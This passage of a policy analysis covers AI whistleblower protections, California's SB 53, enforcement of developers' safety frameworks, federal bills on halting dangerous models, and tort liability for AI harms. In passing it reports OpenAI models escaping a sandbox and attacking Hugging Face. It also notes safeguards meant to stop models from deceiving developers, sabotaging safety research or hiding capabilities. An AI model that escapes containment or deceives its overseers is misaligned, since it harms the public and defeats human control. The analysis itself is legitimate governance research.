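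The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as described on Congress.wiki, would let a dismissed employee complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department didn't act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and the law would ban contracts that waive these rights.

The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate committee on health, education and labour, which Grassley doesn't chair. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November. Several Democratic senators sponsored the bill, so someone may well reintroduce it.

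The European Union already has a broader law, its 2019 whistleblower directive, which member states implement through their own laws. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. As LawAI notes, it also covers family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI.

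| | SB 53 | California's general law | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Current and former employees, contractors | Most people with a work connection to the company |
| Reportable matters | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Violations of law | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, neglected dangers | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
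| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general, federal authorities | Any government agency | Congress, Justice Department and other authorities | Regulators, and sometimes the public |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Not passed | In force through national laws |

The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to justify its decision. In California, she first has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

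The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees who go public if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. California's SB 53 has no such rule. The directive still requires a breach, but it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without violating its wording. A researcher who works in San Francisco would normally have to rely on Californian law, even if her company sells its model in Europe.

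### Hotlines and cash rewards

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether companies benefit when staff use internal reporting channels. They obtained more than a million reports from a firm that runs hotlines for about a thousand listed American companies, and compared the volume of reports with later lawsuits. A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

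A company that receives few reports may therefore have employees who are afraid to report problems, rather than few problems to report. The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble. It also measured ordinary corporate misconduct, and there have been too few AI catastrophes to repeat it for the risks in SB 53. Still, an AI developer's directors should probably worry if their quarterly summary from the anonymous channel is always empty.

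Cash rewards could persuade more people to report. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the federal government and usually keeps 15–30% of what the government recovers. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used court rulings that made the law more or less favourable to whistleblowers to study the effect of incentives on these lawsuits. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, which it probably would not have done if most of the additional claims had been worthless.

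The federal AI bill offers no rewards, and the False Claims Act's rewards would be hard to copy for safety failures. That law can pay whistleblowers well because the government can recover large sums from fraud, while a skipped safety test may leave it nothing to recover. If California gave the engineer 30% of the maximum $1 million penalty, she would get $300,000, a tenth of the $3 million in shares she might lose. But she might have a claim under the False Claims Act itself if the developer lied about its tests to win a federal contract.

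## Laws that make developers follow their own published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 makes AI developers' own safety rules legally binding, so an employee who tells the state's attorney general that her company skipped a test required by those rules is reporting a breach of state law. In 1982, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a general version of this idea, which he called enforced self-regulation. Under it, a company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them.

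### Braithwaite's proposal

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) sets out a scheme in which each company writes rules for its own conduct and the government approves them. Breaking the rules is then an offence. The company also sets up an internal compliance group, which monitors whether people follow the rules and recommends discipline for those who don't. Management can ignore the group's advice, but the director of compliance must then report this to the government.

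This duty to report would help a lot in the case of the outdated biological-weapons test. The engineer would tell the compliance director, who would recommend holding the launch for two weeks. If the chief executive launched anyway, the director would have to tell the regulator, and the chief executive would know this when deciding. Whistleblower law only allows employees to report problems, but this duty would require the director to do so, which would make it harder for management to treat his report as disloyalty. Management could still appoint a director who rarely finds anything to object to.

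Companies are well placed to write the rules because they know their own systems better than officials do and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) describes partial versions of this approach that already existed in aviation, mining and the drug industry.

Ratification stops companies from writing useless rules. Without it, a developer could promise to "consider testing models where appropriate" and keep that promise without ever testing one.

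Like Braithwaite's proposal, SB 53 lets the company write its own rules and punishes it for breaking them, though the penalty is civil instead of criminal. Unlike his proposal, it doesn't require the state to ratify the rules, or a compliance director to tell the state when management overrides him. SB 53 does require an anonymous channel for bringing employees' warnings to the company's directors, but the directors don't have to pass those warnings on to the state.

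### SB 53 step by step

The law's main provision, *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company uses national and international standards and how it defines and assesses its risk thresholds, which California doesn't set.

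The company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

The company has to review its framework every year and can change it at any time without the state's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Suppose the developer with the outdated test decides a week before launch that three weeks of testing is too long, and changes its framework to require two days. It could run the shorter test, launch on time and wait until three weeks after launch to publish the change and explain it. At OpenAI, a committee of the board would see such a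 change "for oversight", but the company's framework doesn't say that the committee has to agree.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They usually have 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model generally counts only if somebody is hurt, and OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

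SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists this among the law's main duties. The summaries give the state some regular information about models that only staff use, which outsiders otherwise hear little about. But they will contain little if a company does little assessment. OpenAI applies its framework to internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only to the risk that a model gets around oversight.

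Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. Customers, rivals and companies that the model has attacked have no claim under this part of the law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53. The European Union's AI Act differs more. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can do this, including by writing and following a safety framework.

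| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents and risks from internal use | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories of the code write and follow a framework |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
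| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Private right of action | None | None | None |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The EU comes closest to ratifying companies' frameworks. The Commission approved the code, which sets out what a framework should contain, but it doesn't approve each company's framework. A company that broke its framework would not automatically owe a fine. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, and the breach of the framework would be evidence of that.

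The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before the Commission could test it.

None of these laws lets a private person sue a developer for violating its framework. If the responsible official doesn't bring a case, whether because they are busy, cautious or friendly with the company, nobody else can. One benefit is that competitors and activists can't sue over every late document, but the chance of punishment then depends on the priorities of one office.

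### What a $1 million fine is worth

A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, the same fine equals more than 17 hours of revenue, which is eighty times as large a share of its annual revenue.

A company that weighs only costs follows a rule when the cost of complying (C) is less than the chance of punishment (p) times the loss if punished (L). In the invented case, the two-week delay costs $20 million and p is about 0.24. If L is a single maximum fine under SB 53, p × L is only about $240,000, so the company would expect to save almost $20 million by skipping the test.

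The attorney general would have to prove 84 violations, each fined at the maximum, before the expected fine exceeded the cost of the delay. It isn't clear how a court would count violations. A skipped test could count as one, or perhaps as one for each model in a family that depended on it, but it's hard to see how a court would get to 84.

A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026 deals with this problem. It would also make developers follow their published frameworks, but with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If the violation lasted as long as the untested model was on sale, the expected fine would exceed the $20 million after 12 weeks.

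Under the EU's rules, the maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion. Even with a 24% chance of paying that fine, the expected loss is $288 million, so running the test is clearly cheaper. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the fine for a first offence involving one test would probably be far smaller.

The fine is only part of L. If a court found that a developer had broken its own safety rules, banks and government agencies might stop doing business with it. Shareholders and injured people could use the finding in lawsuits, and some researchers might not want to work there. The invented case assumed a total loss of $100 million, and under SB 53 at least $99 million of that would have to come from these consequences.

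The law's main threat to a rich developer is probably a public finding that the developer broke its promises. That threat is weaker if the company can settle without admitting anything, or if the attorney general investigates in secret and drops the case without customers ever hearing about it.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over several model releases. The group can't sue, so it has had to rely on publicity and the attorney general.

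The Midas Project's first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

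OpenAI replied that the clause applies only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that the clause was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

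Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release in any case. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for working independently.

OpenAI's position on autonomy seems weak. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. In another case, it treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model was. Had it done the same here, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the clause. The clause's wording is harder to judge, but a company that can decide on launch day what an unclear rule means will rarely conclude that it has broken the rule.

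The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty over the complaint has become public.

The same kind of dispute arose again in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models involved had met OpenAI's Critical standard for cybersecurity. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether they had, the company called the incident unprecedented but didn't answer the question.

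By then OpenAI had moved its legal promises to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May and describes as its framework for the purposes of SB 53. It kept the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which it says can go beyond what the law requires. This probably makes the older document harder to enforce under SB 53, even though OpenAI still uses it to decide how dangerous its models are.

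The Midas Project's September complaint relies on the new document. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report, the group found no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra in the safety reports that OpenAI had published for them.

OpenAI writes in the framework that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The categories are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI promises to document the results of its assessments and to publish "details" when a model launches. It doesn't expressly promise to publish the tier, and it hasn't defined numbered tiers for manipulation.

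So OpenAI could have followed this clause without publishing any numbers, as long as it reviewed the tiers internally. The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53, which requires a large developer releasing a new model to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and of their results. If a tier is the result of such an assessment, leaving it out looks like a violation.

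OpenAI denied the accusation, saying that it publishes its risk evaluation results in its safety reports and frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does rate the models under that older framework, at the High level for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

The complaint may not matter much in practice for those two risks, because the High level closely resembles tier 2 in the new framework and a careful reader can work out the missing tier. It matters more for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack made people worry about most. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for this risk. The safety report for Astra describes a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour but doesn't give the tier for loss of control, so nobody outside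 OpenAI can check whether the safeguards match the level of risk.

An investigator could settle much of this quickly by asking OpenAI for its internal record of Astra's loss-of-control tier. If no record exists, OpenAI probably didn't follow its framework. The Midas Project can't demand the record. As with the February complaint, no penalty has become public. California's attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its first page.

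### Whether the law rewards vague promises

If a company may have to pay for breaking a precise commitment, it has a reason to keep its commitments vague. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

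OpenAI's framework supports this objection. The company "may" ask outside experts for advice and uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Its precise promises are mostly about paperwork, such as reviewing the framework every 12 months. The commitment that matters most for safety is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It would be much harder for the attorney general to prove that OpenAI had accepted too much risk than to prove that a yearly review was late, which would be easy.

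Developers also have reasons besides the law to use vague wording. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, before SB 53 passed, though the company may have expected the law. Some vague wording also reflects real uncertainty. OpenAI says that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and if the law forced OpenAI to choose a number now, that number might be useless.

Legislators have mostly accepted the wording that companies were already using. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and resembled existing industry practice. The more demanding bills failed. SB 53 therefore seems to hold companies to roughly what they had already said. This is still useful, because a company can no longer privately drop a precise promise without breaking the law.

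Braithwaite's answer would be to have the state ratify each framework. Only about a dozen companies publish them, so a few competent officials could read every one and reject phrases like "as appropriate" where a real commitment is possible. The officials would also have to approve every material change, which could delay improvements. If they approved a bad framework, the company could cite the approval in its defense.

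Legislators could also write a few basic rules themselves and leave the rest to the companies. OpenAI asked California to do this in August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, warned that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. SB 53's framework rules apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the smallest developers would be exempt unless California lowered that threshold. His objection is therefore strongest for companies just above the threshold.

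Courts could discourage vague wording without any new law. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. If a judge did this with a framework, OpenAI's admission that its February clause was ambiguous would count against the company. But judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and nobody knows yet which approach Californian courts will take.

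### Who may order a halt

SB 53 allows fines but not orders to stop training or selling a model. Politicians and companies spent much of 2026 arguing about who should have the power to issue such orders, and whether a federal law should also override the states' rules.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have had licensed auditors check every six months whether a developer followed its framework, with full access to its records, staff and systems. But it would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the part that overrides state law. The two sponsors later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The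 News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own bill. The bill would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models and let registered evaluators examine them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and as severe as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

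An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal court in Washington, DC. No federal agency, including the department, could order a halt on its own.

Wiblin adds that the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the department no deference, and an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin isn't sure that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

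This power would do little about the skipped biological-weapons test. To get an order, the government would need evidence that the model could soon help somebody kill more than 50 people, and that evidence would be harder to get without the test. An evaluator could run the test instead, but only with access to the model and enough time before the launch.

Anthropic's bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That could nullify much of SB 53, and California's attorney general would lose his power to enforce those parts. The leaked text also lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin notes that the bill doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep that power. He finds it hard to see why the clause is there unless Anthropic meant to take that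 power away.

Anthropic had said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The argument is therefore largely about whether this bill was strong enough to replace the states' laws.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said a federal law should override state law only narrowly, in exchange for a national standard that is generally stronger. Federal law already does this for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He also pointed out that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't limit regulation by the states or the federal government.

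Cimino promised clearer wording on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He didn't promise that states could order a shutdown, which is what Wiblin most wanted.

Anthropic has reason to distrust a powerful federal regulator. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, and in June export restrictions forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks. A government that dislikes a company could use a broad halting power to punish it, and requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against that. But this doesn't explain why only the Commerce Secretary should be able to ask the judge for an order. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask the same court. The company would still be protected against arbitrary decisions, and a reluctant Commerce Secretary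 could no longer block every case.

Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors better access to information. In comments collected in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also said that it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and gave regulators almost no power to write new rules. If regulators can't write rules, the companies' own frameworks matter more, and so does the vague wording in them.

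The bill's prospects are uncertain, because Democrats have mostly resisted overriding state AI laws and won both chambers of Congress in November. Cimino said that even if it were enacted, states could still pass laws to protect children and whistleblowers. He also said that the bill preserves states' common law on liability, so anyone harmed by a model could still sue its developer in state court.

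## Lawsuits over harm and what they do to safety practice

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but a person injured by an untested model can sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm, and may win far more than $1 million. Tort law already applies to AI developers, as it does to everyone, but people can usually sue only after someone has been hurt.

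Suppose the developer launches on time with the outdated biological-weapons test. Four months later, a customer with some basic training uses the model to make a toxin and poisons 40 people in a restaurant. One of the victims sues the developer for negligence.

### How a negligence claim reaches a skipped test

The victim has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage the law recognises.

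As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, which can include a poisoning victim who never used its model. The developer would probably blame the poisoner. Courts tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a company that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons would struggle to argue that it was. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. AI developers' liability may therefore vary by state.

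To prove a breach, the victim has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have run the test. If the law required the test in order to prevent this sort of harm, breaking the law is strong evidence of carelessness. Industry custom also matters, so a company that tests an earlier version of a model looks careless if every other frontier developer tests the final version.

A developer can't always defend itself by pointing out that its competitors skip the test too. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the idea into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

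B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm.

This resembles the earlier condition C < p × L, but there p was the chance of punishment and L was only the company's own loss. Hand's L includes everyone's losses. Suppose the test costs $20 million in delay and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion attack by one percentage point. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. Hand's formula is hard to apply here because nobody has a reliable estimate of P for a biological attack.

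Causation is probably the hardest part of the victim's case. She has to show that a new test would have found the dangerous ability, that the developer would then have added safeguards, that the safeguards would have stopped this customer, and that he wouldn't simply have used another model. If each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is only 41%, which is below the "more likely than not" standard she has to meet. In other cases, the victim may not know that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login.

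The victim in the restaurant can easily prove damage. But if the police had arrested the poisoner on his way there, nobody would have had a negligence claim, even though the developer would have been just as careless.

### Strict liability and public nuisance

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Training frontier models could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list, and they usually don't apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control.

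Product liability law is another route to strict liability, or something close to it, if a court treats a model as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, treating the chatbot app as a product for those claims. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). When such cases settle, higher courts don't rule on whether product liability law applies.

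Under strict liability, the poisoned woman would still have to prove causation, but she wouldn't need to prove that the developer should have run the test. The developer would have a reason to run any test that costs less than the harm it prevents, whether or not its framework requires the test, and no reason to run a useless test just to look careful. But the developer might give up a model that does a great deal of good, because it would pay for the harm and receive only part of the benefit.

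A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a whole community's health, safety or use of property. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues in its own suit over the Hugging Face attack that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A state can bring a nuisance claim without identifying an individual victim, and a court can order the defendant to stop. Judges disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court upheld most of a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

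| | Negligence | Strict liability | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | Carelessness caused an injury | A dangerous activity or defective product caused an injury | An unreasonable interference with a community |
| Usual claimant | Injured person | Injured person | State or city |
| Main remedy | Damages | Damages | An order to stop or repair the harm |
| Action before anyone is hurt | Rare | Rare | Possible if the threat is serious |

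Companies pay damages after the harm, so damages prevent it only if managers expect to pay them and change their plans. An injunction can stop the conduct directly, but a judge will want good evidence of a serious threat. The order also has to tell the company specifically what to do, such as "run the three-week test on the final version before release." If it only said "develop AI safely," nobody could say whether the company had obeyed.

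### The case for relying on liability

The best argument for liability is that the developer usually knows more about its model than any regulator. A regulator has to decide which tests to require before it knows what will go wrong. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has to find the useful precautions itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts can consider each case after the facts are known, and that companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

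In the example above, the test prevents $50 million of expected harm. If victims recovered all their losses in half of such cases, running the test would save the developer $25 million in expected damages, more than the $20 million cost of the delay. If victims recovered their losses in only a quarter of cases, the test would save $12.5 million, so skipping it would be cheaper, even though it would be negligent. Problems with proof therefore weaken the incentive to test even when the company could easily pay for the harm.

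Insurers could make the incentive more immediate, because a higher premium is due now and a lawsuit may never come. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) reports that panellists at a 2024 RAND event thought insurers could demand testing, monitoring and documentation. One of the four panellists worked for an insurance trade association, but the idea is reasonable, since an insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to check whether the tests were done. The insurer also needs to understand the tests well enough to set a premium, which insurers may not yet be able to do.

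The RAND panellists disagreed about whether courts or regulators would handle AI better. Courts are flexible, but they act after harm has occurred, their decisions vary by state, and judges often lack technical knowledge. Expert witnesses can help judges with technical questions, but many of the best-qualified experts have close professional or social ties to the developers.

### Harms too large to pay for

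A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of damage, even a court that always ordered full compensation could collect only a tenth of the damages, so the developer's incentive to prevent the disaster would be about a tenth of what it should be. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be no lawsuit.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while the company and the courts still function, which they might not after a catastrophe.

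Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If courts added $10 billion to the compensation for each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $1 billion for every such release (0.1 × $10 billion), which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

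The calculation is correct, but a jury would have to guess both probabilities, and the experts on each side could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Existing law is also an obstacle. California generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $200 million of damage, Weil's method would set the award at 50 times that. The method also works only if the smaller accident happens first, but it is one of the few proposals that would make a developer pay for a catastrophe before it happens.

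Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, but insurers might refuse to sell enough of it. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Anthropic noted that the company had warned, in a November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear accidents in 1957 by capping the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available. This helped victims get paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident causes.

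### Slow cases and optimistic developers

A tort case can take several years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. If a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, it would release about 16 during a five-year lawsuit. Most claims that could succeed also settle before judgment, so courts develop the law slowly. The threat of a long, expensive case or the cost of a settlement can still make a company more careful.

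How well liability deters carelessness also depends on what developers believe about their own models. A company that wrongly thinks its model is safe expects few lawsuits and launches early, while a more careful competitor waits. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. They therefore want regulation to require certain precautions from every developer, however confident it is. They also worry that negligence law could discourage companies from investigating risks, since the records might later help a plaintiff.

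In 2022, the European Commission tried to make such cases easier to prove by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised product liability rules serve some of the same aims. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they only compensate individuals who have suffered harm, so they don't cover near misses.

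### What malpractice suits did for medicine

Doctors have faced negligence suits for much longer than AI developers, so medicine should offer better evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care across places or periods in which doctors faced more or less liability, for example because a state had capped damages.

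| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Some or limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

These are poor results for a system meant to make care safer. They suggest that slightly more or less liability usually made little difference. They don't show that doctors would be just as careful with no liability, because every state in the studies had some.

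Anaesthesia seems to be an exception. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up about 3% of the doctors covered by the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for about 12% of its malpractice payouts. A committee of Harvard anaesthetists examined the accidents and wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues published the standards in 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the same year.

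The malpractice costs came first, but there were other pressures. A 1982 television documentary had alarmed the public about anaesthesia deaths, leaders of the profession were already campaigning for safety, and better monitors were becoming available. The effect of the new standards is also hard to measure. Serious accidents at the Harvard hospitals became rarer, but they were already rare. Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have their blood oxygen monitored with a pulse oximeter or not. The device detected many more episodes of low oxygen but didn't significantly reduce complications. Even a trial of that size could miss an effect on very rare deaths.

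One likely reason for the difference is that most negligent doctors are never sued. Localio and colleagues (1991) found that only 8 of 280 patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a malpractice claim. With so few claims, p in the company's calculation is tiny. Insurance weakens the incentive further, because a careless doctor often pays about the same premium as a careful one in the same specialty.

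In anaesthesia, the accidents were easier to notice and explain. If a healthy patient goes in for a minor operation and comes out with brain damage, the family will ask why. Many of the worst accidents happened because the patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. The remedy was affordable, and the Harvard hospitals shared an insurer that saw all the claims and had reason to prevent more of them.

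Like the Harvard hospitals, an AI developer is a large organisation that would pay for many accidents itself and can change its procedures quickly. Liability therefore has a decent chance of improving precautions against familiar failures, such as a test environment with an open internet connection. Liability will probably do less about a danger that nobody knows how to measure or fix.

### Florida's request for outside approval

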